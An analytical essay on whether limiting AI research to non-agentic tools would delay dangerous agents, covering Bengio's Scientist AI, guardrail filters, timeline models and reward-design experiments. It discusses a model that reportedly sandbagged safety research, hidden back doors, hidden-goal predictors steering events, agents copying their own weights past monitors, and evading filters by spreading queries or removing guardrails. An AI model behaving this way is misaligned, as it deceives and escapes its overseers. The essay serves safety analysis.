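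Preparation would begin with simulated contests in which some services design attacks and others design defences. The simulations could exaggerate what attackers can do. Governments would then build the defences that held up, using far more resources than any likely attacker would have, and would monitor for dangerous physical capabilities. None of this requires the new agents to share human values.

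The worry about a planning overhang is that strong tools make the first agents more dangerous. Strong tools also help defenders, who have a head start and more computers, but the defenders have to use them. They would need to agree on surveillance, pay for protection against a threat that had not yet appeared, and find nearly every weakness, whereas an attacker might need only one. A tools-only rule could give defenders time for this work but wouldn't ensure that they did it.

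### How a Scientist AI would do research

Drexler was mainly concerned with how to organise research, whereas Bengio and colleagues worry more about what happens inside a single system, because training can produce goals that nobody intended. Language models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards the models for achieving results. The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would instead learn to explain its data.

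Its first component is a world model, which takes observations and generates theories about what caused them. The theories are statements in ordinary or formal language, linked as causes and effects. The weight of a theory T, given data D, follows Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

The first factor measures how well the theory predicts the data, and the second favours simple theories. Ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less likely before the data are considered. The system keeps every theory that remains plausible instead of settling on one.

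It also treats text differently than a language model does. If a web page states that a drug works, the only observed fact is that somebody wrote this. Whether the drug works is a separate, unobserved fact, which may or may not be one of the causes of the statement.

The second component is an inference machine. Given a question X and a possible answer Y, it returns a probability that averages over the theories:

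P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T), summed over all theories T

Suppose a researcher's training run keeps failing, and two theories are equally likely: the data contain errors, or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) is too high. A lower learning rate would fix the run with probability 0.1 under the first theory and 0.9 under the second. The inference machine should average the two and answer 0.5. A system that relied on one theory would give a confident answer that was wrong half the time. In practice nobody can list all the theories, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried methods for doing this only on short theories in narrow fields.

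To do research, the system must also suggest experiments. It favours those with a high expected information gain, which is the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about the theories:

gain(e) = H(T) − average of H(T | result of e)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit. If the researcher tries a lower learning rate, either result will leave one theory with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, which is an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The test therefore gains about 0.53 bits of information. Moving the same run to a faster chip gains none, because both theories predict that it will fail again.

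There are too many possible experiments to calculate the information gain of each one. Bengio and colleagues would have the system practise on imaginary cases. It would pick a candidate experiment, draw a theory at random according to the weights, and draw a result that the theory predicts. One network could learn from many such cases to estimate information gain, and another could learn to propose experiments that score well. People would then run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would begin again.

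The Scientist AI keeps no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same answer. Bengio and colleagues regard the lack of memory as a safeguard, since an agent needs a lasting record of its goal and situation.

In biology or medicine, people would stay involved in this cycle because experiments require skilled laboratory work. Most AI experiments run on computers, so a short script could start the suggested experiment, collect the result and request the next one. AI research is therefore the field in which the Scientist AI would be easiest to automate.

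### How it could become an agent

An outer loop would turn the Scientist AI into an agent, because each new query could supply the memory that the system lacks. Bengio and colleagues warn that even asking for a plan of action could bring back some of the dangers of agents, because searching for a plan that is likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward.

One planned use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that estimates whether an action proposed by another AI would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. A guardrail may not be enough if the agent hides its intentions, so developers might also have to restrict how they build the agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that "a good starting point" would be a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails still attached.

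Another planned use is to help people find out whether and how they could build a reliably safe superintelligent agent. Bengio and colleagues say people may need such an agent to defend themselves against a rogue system. A hostile group could create a rogue system by converting a strong non-agentic AI into an agent, in which case the non-agentic AI would have contributed to the need for a defensive agent.

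The guardrail creates a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, because a more capable agent could get around the guardrail. Guarding against very capable agents therefore requires a very capable predictor, and anyone who stole that predictor would have most of what is needed to build such an agent.

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal where Bengio is scientific director, is now developing the Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current direction of its research. LawZero also expects the system to speed up work in several fields, including AI safety. Any actions, such as searches or the use of other software, would come from separate code that people can inspect. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train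 and evaluate core parts of the system at scale.

The programme therefore allows for agents eventually, but aims to have a trustworthy predictor in place first, so that people can use it to decide which agents to build and to supervise them afterwards. How much time they would have depends on how quickly someone less careful copied the predictor.

### Why trust a system without goals?

Bengio and colleagues would give this work to a non-agentic system mainly because an agentic one might not be trustworthy. If a laboratory asks an AI with goals of its own to help design the next AI, it might use the design to advance those goals, for example by proposing code with a back door that human reviewers can't detect. It could also hold back its best work. OpenAI found in 2026 that one of its models had quietly done worse work on some safety research.

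A system without goals would still make mistakes, but it would have no reason to hide them or make them serve a purpose, so ordinary tests and reviews would be more likely to find them. If this is right, people could accept much more help from such a system than from an equally capable agent.

The argument is good if the system really has no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for this. Its main requirement, consequence invariance, is that training must never favour a predictor because of what its answers would cause in the world. The predictor may still forecast consequences.

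The requirement matters because accurate predictions can still influence events. In the paper's example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the odds. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is accurate because the system publishes it. A predictor with a hidden goal of bringing the number to 10 could forecast "up" whenever the number was below 10 and "down" whenever it was above, and its forecasts would still be accurate. Something similar could happen in AI research if a forecast that one approach will succeed attracted the money and people that made it succeed.

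Consequence invariance rules out this strategy by a symmetry. Let b(z) be how far the forecast leans towards "up" when the number is z. Nothing in the setup distinguishes up from down, so the predictor must treat mirror-image situations in mirror-image ways:

b(−z) = −b(z)

Steering towards 10 requires a lean towards "up" at both 5 and −5, which breaks the rule. Bengio and colleagues point out that steering towards 0 does not break it, so the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has. They require this property only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will make uneven errors.

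Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues limit the probability of this with a product:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

They group possible predictors by training score. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were, hypothetically, one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, or very large errors, which random variation hardly ever produces. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours harmful outcomes.

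Nobody yet knows either number for a real system. The most doubtful case is a network that has learned to plan internally because planning helps it predict. Such networks might be rare among all possible networks but common among the best predictors. Bengio and colleagues reply that even a hidden planner would have to give a coordinated set of wrong answers, which the training penalises. To expose hidden reasoning, their design has the system state the intermediate claims behind its answers and assign each a probability. They accept that the system might still hold beliefs it can't put into words.

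The design also has practical gaps. It depends on sorting huge amounts of text into observed facts and records of what people claimed, but the paper gives only requirements for this step, not a finished algorithm. Because most text consists of claims, critics might doubt that the system would learn to judge truth in fields with few direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues answer that the system must always consider "the claim is true" as one possible explanation of why somebody made the claim. They assume this will work across fields, and say experiments need to test that assumption.

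The formal case also covers less than the original trust argument, because it deals with harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones and leaves out honest mistakes. A single wrong answer to "Does this code contain a back door?" could let through a flaw that another AI had planted. Laboratories would still need other checks, so *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as a complement to independent verification and operational controls, with the predictor helping to anticipate risks.

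Drexler suggested a way to get safe help from untrusted systems. Developers could use earlier versions of these systems and have many variants compete to write the shortest program that can learn a broad range of tasks. A program strongly selected for shortness has little room for knowledge of the world or a plan to change it. Developers would then train it on data they choose. The method might guard against elaborate plots, but it is less convincing against the danger Bengio and colleagues describe, because a back door can be very short.

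### Honest answers for a reckless builder

People can misuse even a trustworthy system, because its accurate predictions also help someone who wants to build a powerful agent quickly and cares little about the danger.

Suppose such a builder has 10,000 ideas for improving an agent, of which 100 work, and each takes a day to test. Without help, the builder needs about 100 days of testing for every success. A predictor that recommends 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones would recommend 80 good ideas and 495 bad ones. About one recommendation in seven would work, so the builder would need about a week of testing per success. The figures are invented, but they show that a system can greatly speed up the development of agents without writing code or taking any action.

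The absence of sabotage also helps those building agentic AI. A laboratory that uses agents it doesn't trust has to spend time checking their work for hidden flaws, or accept the risk. A trustworthy predictor would reduce that time or risk for everybody. If the trust argument is correct, it is therefore also a reason to expect T_tools, the time to powerful agents with help from tools only, to be shorter.

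Honest answers from a non-agentic AI could still slow down some builders. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between people who don't understand the size of the risk and people who understand it and go ahead anyway. A builder in the first group might ask whether the planned agent is likely to escape control, get an answer of 20%, and stop. An agent whose goals favored creating a successor might have given a lower estimate. A builder in the second group wouldn't ask, or would ask only how to make the agent more capable.

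LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* acknowledges this limit. It says that the system's training is meant to keep it from flattering or scheming, but that this does not make it moral. The predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it has no motivation to uphold that principle. The formal safety case does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor, which are the two main ways a Scientist AI could shorten the path to dangerous agents.

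### Withholding answers about AI research

A predictor with no goals won't refuse a request because it disapproves. Any refusal has to come from the code around it. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a second copy of the Scientist AI should judge whether a question or its answer was too dangerous. The 2026 version makes the rule precise. The designers first describe a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the system calculates

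Δ = log-odds of H if it releases the answer − log-odds of H if it withholds the answer

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If Δ reaches a threshold α, the user gets a symbol that means "no prediction".

LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. That risk is far too high, so the user gets no prediction.

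The same filter could in principle cover AI research, with H defined as somebody building an agent that escapes human control. But an agent results from thousands of small improvements, and no single answer is comparable to the recipe for a toxin. Suppose H starts with a probability of 10%, each answer to a builder raises its log-odds by 0.001, and α is 0.1. Every answer passes the filter easily, but after 1,000 answers the log-odds have risen by 1 and the probability of H is about 23%.

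Bengio and colleagues partly allow for this. The filter can take earlier queries into account, and they set a separate limit on the added risk from everything the system releases. But their result assumes that the filter would keep the total risk within this limit if the predictions were exactly right. That assumption is the one most in doubt for AI research, because a builder could spread questions over many accounts or mix them with harmless ones, and each answer would still be a small step.

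A much stricter threshold would catch the small steps. The designers would have to set α at 0.0001 to guarantee that 1,000 answers raised the log-odds by no more than 0.1 in total. The filter would then block almost any useful answer about machine learning, including help finding ordinary bugs.

Safety research would suffer in particular, because many of its questions are also useful to people who want to build agents:

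| Question for the predictor | Use in safety research | Use in building agents |
|---|---|---|
| Will an agent trained this way hide mistakes from its supervisors? | Identifies a dangerous training method | Shows which version customers can rely on |
| Which of two reward functions will let an agent work alone for longer? | Helps forecast when dangerous agents will arrive | Saves a training run |
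| Will this monitor catch an agent that tries to copy its own weights? | Tests a defence | Removes a reason to delay release |

An ideal filter would handle these cases well because it would compare the total risk with and without the answer, and release any answer that prevented more harm than it caused. The filter would have to predict who will see the answer and what they will do with it, perhaps years later. If a user claimed to be a safety researcher, the system would treat the claim only as evidence that somebody had typed those words. Checking identities and limiting access to approved laboratories would probably be more reliable, though those laboratories may also be building agents.

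Bengio and colleagues measure added risk against a system that never answers, so a filter that blocked every query would add no risk by this measure, even though it would be useless. They note that this baseline makes sense only where withholding an answer is the cautious choice. If other companies are building agents anyway, refusing to help safety researchers may be dangerous.

Developers could instead leave out knowledge of AI research. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a general Scientist AI to train narrower ones that know only one field of science. A version for medicine might know a great deal about proteins but very little about training neural networks. This would preserve many of the tool's benefits while giving builders of agents much less help, and it would be harder to get around than a filter. But developers would lose the AI safety work that is one of the main reasons for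 building the system, unless a few closely guarded laboratories kept the general version.

Filters also restrict only people who have to use them. In LawZero's design, the guardrail is part of the code surrounding the predictor, so anyone with a copy of the predictor's weights could run it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone can't prevent misuse, and call for security around the system as well as legislation and international treaties.

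## Models of how much time tools would save

The time a tool saves researchers depends on how much of their work it speeds up, and by how much. Computer engineers combine two similar quantities in Amdahl's law to calculate the gain from a faster processor.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI, and AI makes a share f of the work go s times faster. The rest of the work still takes 1 − f, and the faster part now takes f/s. The whole project therefore goes

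S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f). A tool that does half of the work instantly can only double the pace.

Suppose, with invented figures, that agents able to do an AI researcher's whole job are 12 years away if people work without AI help. Suppose also that tools speed up half of the work fivefold, and that weaker agents, where the law allows them, speed up nine-tenths of it tenfold.

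| Help allowed | f | s | Speed-up | Years to highly capable agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1 | 12 |
| Tools only | 0.5 | 5 | 1.67 | 7.2 |
| Tools and agents | 0.9 | 10 | 5.26 | 2.3 |

Under a tools-only rule, the date comes 4.8 years earlier than with no AI help and 4.9 years later than with no rule. The rule therefore achieves about half the delay here that a ban on all AI help would.

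In this example, the share f matters more than the speed s. An instant tool that still helped with half the work would cut the wait from 7.2 years to 6. A tool that was no faster but helped with 80% of the work would cut it to 4.3.

Keeping a person in charge of every step limits both numbers. If the person's part of a task takes a fifth of the time the whole task used to take, s can't exceed 5, however good the tool becomes.

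Amdahl's law also assumes that people spend the time they save on the rest of the work. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect that once AI can do 95% of the tasks in AI research, researchers will move to the remaining 5%, which will get 20 times as much effort as before. The formula gives the same figure, since 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. But 20 times the effort may not finish those tasks in a twentieth of the time, especially if they need rare skills or must be done in a fixed order.

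### A rule that collapses after five years

Suppose the tools-only rule in the example holds for five years and then fails. By then researchers have done work that would have taken 5 × 1.67 = 8.3 years unaided. The remaining 3.7 years' worth goes 5.26 times faster with agents, so highly capable agents arrive about 0.7 years, or a little over eight months, after the rule fails.

Other rules that lasted equally long would leave more of the work undone:

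| What the law allows for five years | Unaided years' worth of work done | Months from collapse to highly capable agents | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI research | 0 | 27 | 7.3 |
| AI research without AI help | 5 | 16 | 6.3 |
| AI research with tools only | 8.3 | 8 | 5.7 |

Without any rule, the agents would have arrived after 2.3 years, so even the tools-only rule has delayed them by more than three years. Each year the rule lasts postpones their arrival by 1 − 1.67/5.26 = 0.68 years, or about eight months, and shortens the time between the rule's collapse and their arrival by nearly four months.

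A government gains from the rule if it uses the five years to improve its defences. If it waits for agents to reappear before acting, it has eight months to prepare, compared with more than two years without the rule. The planning overhang makes a late collapse even worse.

The eight-month estimate depends heavily on the assumption that good research agents are ready on the day the rule fails. Developers might first have to train them and write their scaffolds. If this took six months, and research continued at the tools-only pace during that time, highly capable agents would arrive about a year after the rule failed.

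The example also treats every year's worth of work as the same mixture of tasks. Researchers with good tools might well do the easy parts first and leave until last the tenth of the work that even agents can't speed up. That tenth is 1.2 years' worth, and the wait after the collapse would be about 1.3 years. On the other hand, the example holds f and s constant, whereas real tools would improve over five years and leave agents less to do.

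### When AI improves its own software

Better tools can speed up further improvements to tools. Eth and Davidson examine the extreme case, in which AI can do every task in AI research. They ask whether progress in software (algorithms, training methods, data and scaffolds) could then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

They take it seriously because training a leading model requires far more computation than running it. By their estimate, the chips that trained one such model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. If each copy could do a researcher's job, the research workforce would grow enormously as soon as training finished. They add that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, which would temporarily reduce the gain.

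In one hypothetical example, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the times are 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling requires.

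Eth and Davidson express this with a number r, the returns to software research. It is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. One doubling of software therefore multiplies the total effort by 2^(1/r), and the effort that each doubling takes grows by the same factor. Since twice as many AI researchers are now doing the work, each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2

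times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a month. If r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing further. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes equally long. No real process could continue the second pattern for ever, because r must fall as software approaches physical limits.

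A tools-only rule breaks this loop. Eth and Davidson describe an explosion "with humans completely cut out of the cycle", in which better software means more researchers. Under the rule, the researchers are people. Better software raises s, but Amdahl's law still limits the speed-up to 1/(1 − f). Once tools are close to that limit, research effort stops growing, and each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, rather than half that. Even if r is 3, a first doubling that takes 30 days would be followed by doublings of 38, 48 and 60 days.

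However, f could also rise. A person can ask a tool for one line of code or for a program that tests ten thousand training settings overnight, and under many definitions such a fixed program is still a tool. If every doubling of software halved the share of the work that people had to do, the feedback would be as strong as it is with AI researchers. A rule's definition of a step determines how much work one person can start with a single decision, so that definition may matter more than the value of r.

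Forethought, which published Eth and Davidson's analysis, forecasts progress more broadly across science and technology in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. If both trends continue, the number of AI researchers that companies can run will grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Forethought expects a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years once AI contributes as much research as people do. Progress would be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can reason or simulate instead of waiting for slow physical experiments.

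People would not speed up along with the technology. Forethought compares their position to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Forethought is describing society as a whole, but under a tools-only rule the comparison would apply to AI researchers too. A researcher who already gets more suggestions than they can read would gain little from twenty-five times as many copies of a tool.

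Forethought's later estimates of how large an explosion could be depend on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the author explained that the estimate of this distance came from interviewing people about possible improvements beyond the efficiency of the brain and asking them to guess the size of the gains. When a critic said the paper understated the uncertainty, the author agreed that a much wider range would be fair, which would make very dramatic explosions more probable. The limit matters less under a tools-only rule, because research that moved at the pace of its human staff would take much longer to get near it.

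### Does research need more chips?

Estimates of r mostly come from periods when researchers' computing power for experiments grew every year. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for reinforcement learning. After allowing for improvements that these measures miss, their best guess is 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the chips in their scenario are fixed. This range includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

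Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest a larger correction. The two authors, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that leading laboratories spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power and the rest on staff. In a standard economic model, that makes the amount of effective research

F = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

where K is the computing power for experiments and L is the labour of people or AI. Doubling both doubles F, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.26. Doubling research on a fixed stock of chips would take eight times as much labour. Ho and Whitfill find that this divides the effective value of r by three, which brings all their estimates below 1. If labour can substitute for chips even less than this formula allows, adding AI researchers eventually achieves nothing at all.

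Eth and Davidson list several ways around the shortage of computing power. More efficient software lets each experiment use less of it. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run begins, stop it once the result is clear, or concentrate on prompts and scaffolds, which need little computation. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that small experiments may reveal less as the best models grow, and that all these workarounds could slow progress even if they succeed.

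Neither side has good data. Ho and Whitfill used papers on language processing as one measure of research effort, but this leaves out the ideas from computer vision that language models also rely on. The usual growth model also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts almost immediate success, even though experiments take time to run. The division by three is therefore a reason to doubt an explosion, but it is too uncertain to rule one out.

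The dispute has a large effect on the worked example. If the speed-ups of 1.67 and 5.26 apply only to labour, and labour contributes to research as in Ho and Whitfill's formula, tools speed up research by a factor of 1.67^(1/3) = 1.19 and agents speed it up by a factor of 5.26^(1/3) = 1.74.

| | Speed-ups apply to all research | Speed-ups apply to labour only |
|---|---|---|
| Years with tools only | 7.2 | 10.1 |
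| Years with tools and agents | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Years from a collapse after five years to highly capable agents | 0.7 | 3.5 |

If computing power limits research this much, a tools-only rule delays agents by about three years instead of five. But the rule collapses far less suddenly, because agents also have to wait for chips and can't rush through the remaining work.

Keeping people in the loop also adds proportionally less delay when experiments are slow. If a test takes ten minutes and a person needs an hour to read the result and start the next one, the cycle takes seven times as long as it would with an agent. If the test takes three weeks and the person needs a day, the cycle is only about 5% longer. Choosing the right experiment also matters more when computing power is scarce, and a good predictor used as a tool can help with that choice. So tools may be nearly as useful as agents for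 large training runs, even if they are much less useful for quick tests of code.

Training takes time that extra researchers can't remove. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first training run after full automation takes two months and that better algorithms make each run shorter than the last. If every run takes 90% as long as the previous one, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, the limit is eight months. They conclude that training would probably delay an explosion, not prevent one. If people had to approve every run, the wait for approval would matter more as the runs got shorter.

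Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more useful than further modelling. A laboratory could randomly assign its researchers different computing budgets and compare how many improvements they found, or test whether methods discovered in small runs still work in large ones. If it also gave some researchers tools and others agents, the results would be direct evidence about T_tools.

### When might AI research become fully automatic?

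Forecasters disagree about when agents will be able to do all of AI research, largely because they disagree about the feedback loop. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only runaway within three years. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be very confident that AI could keep improving by many orders of magnitude on fixed chips and roughly fixed data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo expects this automation to solve the weaknesses that make others doubt it, such as how much data AI needs to learn something new.

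Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, a long timeline by the standards of late 2026 but much shorter than his used to be. When Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025, the opening section was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

Others have shortened their forecasts further. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. The forecast changed partly because AI has progressed quickly in fields where a computer can check the answer, and partly because METR found that AI has already accelerated progress at Anthropic. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and scientists at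 OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, and urged governments to act.

These are forecasts of T_free, since they assume that companies keep using agents. They have very different consequences for a tools-only rule. Suppose the rule starts today and collapses after three years, and that tools speed up research 1.67 times and agents 5.26 times, as in the original example. If T_free is one year, which is close to Kokotajlo's view, tools will have done nearly all the work when the rule collapses, and agents will finish it in less than three weeks. If T_free is 14 years, as Erdil's median for the broader goal of full automation would suggest, agents will still need 13 years. On the shorter timeline, a government could not count on any warning after a collapse, so it would have to keep the rule firmly in place or use the three years well.

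Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that forecasts of AI's abilities are a poor guide to when society will change. They regard advanced AI as transformative but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital, for instance, has to rearrange its work and settle who is liable for errors before it can benefit much from a highly capable agent. If they are right, society would have more time after such agents arrive, and the eight months in the example would be less alarming than they sound.

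This argument is more convincing for hospitals than for AI companies, which can use agents in their own research without waiting for anyone else to adapt. The leading AI companies have already reorganised much of their work around agents. But if institutions adapt slowly, they also need a long time to make the reforms and build the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend, which is a reason to value the years a tools-only rule adds.

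### Could a closed laboratory produce general superintelligence?

Many growth models assume that automating AI research would quickly lead to AI that is better than people at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts this, arguing that AI systems become good at what they practise and that AI companies lack the data for them to practise most kinds of work.

Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but few records of people doing the job well. Reed's example is the board game Dominion. The internet has plenty of strategy advice for it, and Claude can write persuasively about the game but isn't great at playing it. A more efficient learning algorithm wouldn't help where the necessary data don't exist.

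Reed doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap, because researchers in a closed data centre couldn't reliably tell whether their simulations were right. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one standard test. In business or politics, the best evidence is what customers and voters actually do, which nobody can observe in advance. A laboratory that improved its AI only against its own tests might therefore see scores rise with little real progress. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

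Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, takes the opposite view in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He argues that people might have very little chance of competing with or controlling a system trained entirely inside a data centre. If nobody slows down, he puts the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three. An AI might not need every human skill to be that dangerous. Cyberattacks, for example, consist largely of computer work that AI can practise in a laboratory.

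Even if Reed is right, T_free may not be any longer for an agent that does AI research, because most of that work is programming and experiments on computers. The difference would come afterwards, when the new agents still had to learn about the rest of the economy by working in it. Tools could give them a head start, because whenever a customer asks a tool for a plan, carries it out and reports what happened, the tool's developer can keep a record of the task, the advice and the result. Ten years of lawful tool use could produce much of the practice data that Reed says companies lack, and that data could be used to train agents if the rule failed.

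## Experiments in which models design the training of agents

Growth models require an estimate of how much of AI research a tool can do, and only experiments can provide it. Since 2023, researchers have tested part of this question by having AI systems write reward functions, learning rules and practice tasks, then training agents with them. In some of these experiments, the AI system only returned text.

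### How a training setup shapes an agent

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe an agent's behaviour as a policy, which gives the probability of each action in view of the history so far. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average value of

J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The environment determines what the agent can do and what follows from each action, and the learning rule turns the rewards into changes to the weights. Chance and the starting network also matter, but the same network can become very different agents in different setups.

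Even one number, such as the discount factor γ, can make a large difference. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value if γ is 0.99 but less than 0.003% if γ is 0.9, so an agent trained with the lower γ will hardly learn to plan that far ahead.

Developers store all of this as code and settings, so a system that only writes text can shape an agent. Here is an invented reward function for a robot hand that has to turn a cup:

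```
def reward(angle_error, hand_to_cup, spin_speed):
    turned = exp(-2.0 * angle_error)
    near = exp(-10.0 * hand_to_cup)
    too_fast = max(0, spin_speed - 0.5)
    return turned + 0.3 * near - 0.2 * too_fast
```

The function rewards the hand for turning the cup and for staying close to it, and penalises fast spinning. A hand that holds the cup without turning it gets about 23% of the maximum score. Changing 0.3 to 3 raises that score to 75%, and training may then produce a robot that holds the cup and never tries to turn it.

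### Eureka

People have usually written reward functions by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89% said the rewards they designed were less than optimal. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to write the functions instead.

GPT-4 received the source code of a simulated environment, without any existing reward function, and a short description of the task. It returned 16 reward functions. A fixed program trained a simulated robot with each one and scored the robots on a separate measure of success supplied by people. The program then prompted GPT-4 to write 16 improved versions of the best reward function, using a record of how each of its terms had changed during training. Each search lasted five rounds, and the team ran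 five searches per task, so GPT-4 could write up to 400 reward functions per task.

The team tried this on 29 tasks with 10 types of robot, including four-legged walkers, a drone and humanlike hands. They compared GPT-4's reward functions with ones written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Every robot learned with the same algorithm, whose settings those researchers had tuned for their own rewards. GPT-4's functions matched or beat the human ones on all nine tasks in one collection and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in another, or 83% overall. The average improvement was 52% on a scale that measures gains relative to the human-written rewards. Some of this advantage may come from the number of attempts, since few people would write 400 versions by hand.

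GPT-4's first reward functions were worse than the human-written ones, and it needed feedback to do better. Asking for 32 functions at once gave worse results than asking for two rounds of 16. When the feedback included only the success score, without the record of individual reward terms, the average result on the nine tasks fell by 28.6%. The best functions often had little in common with the human ones, especially on hard tasks.

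The data filter of Singhal and colleagues also ran without people, but it still counted as a tool because its outputs had no effect on what it did next. In Eureka, by contrast, the training results went back to GPT-4 and changed its next attempt, even though GPT-4 wrote only code and ordinary software did the training. The whole system was therefore an agent, though a very narrow one that could only propose another reward function.

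A strict tools-only rule would forbid that loop, but following the rule would add little time. With the five searches running side by side, a person would have to copy over the results and start the training five times. If this took half an hour each time, it would add two and a half hours. GPT-4 would receive the same prompts and return the same kind of code, so there is no reason to expect the robots to perform worse.

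### Speeding up the training of Gemini

Better reward functions for simulated robots do little to help build general-purpose agents. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) applied a similar loop to the software behind Google's own language models. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. The system picks an earlier version from a database, shows it to a Gemini model with other attempts and their scores, and asks for a change. It then runs and scores the new version, adds it to the database, and repeats the process.

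One of AlphaEvolve's targets was low-level software that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. Chips break a large multiplication into smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the hardware. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the block size that made the software 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The automated search took days, whereas engineers had previously needed months for this type of tuning.

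Amdahl's law explains why a 23% speed-up saved so little. If the software took a share f of the training time, then

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

and f is about 0.05. Even instant multiplication in this part of the program would have shortened training by only about 5%. Novikov and colleagues also report a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres, and they call the gains to AlphaEvolve's own development "moderate", with months between one improvement and the next.

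According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers now regularly use the system in designing the company's next AI chips, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are selected successes, so they are weak evidence of the average gain.

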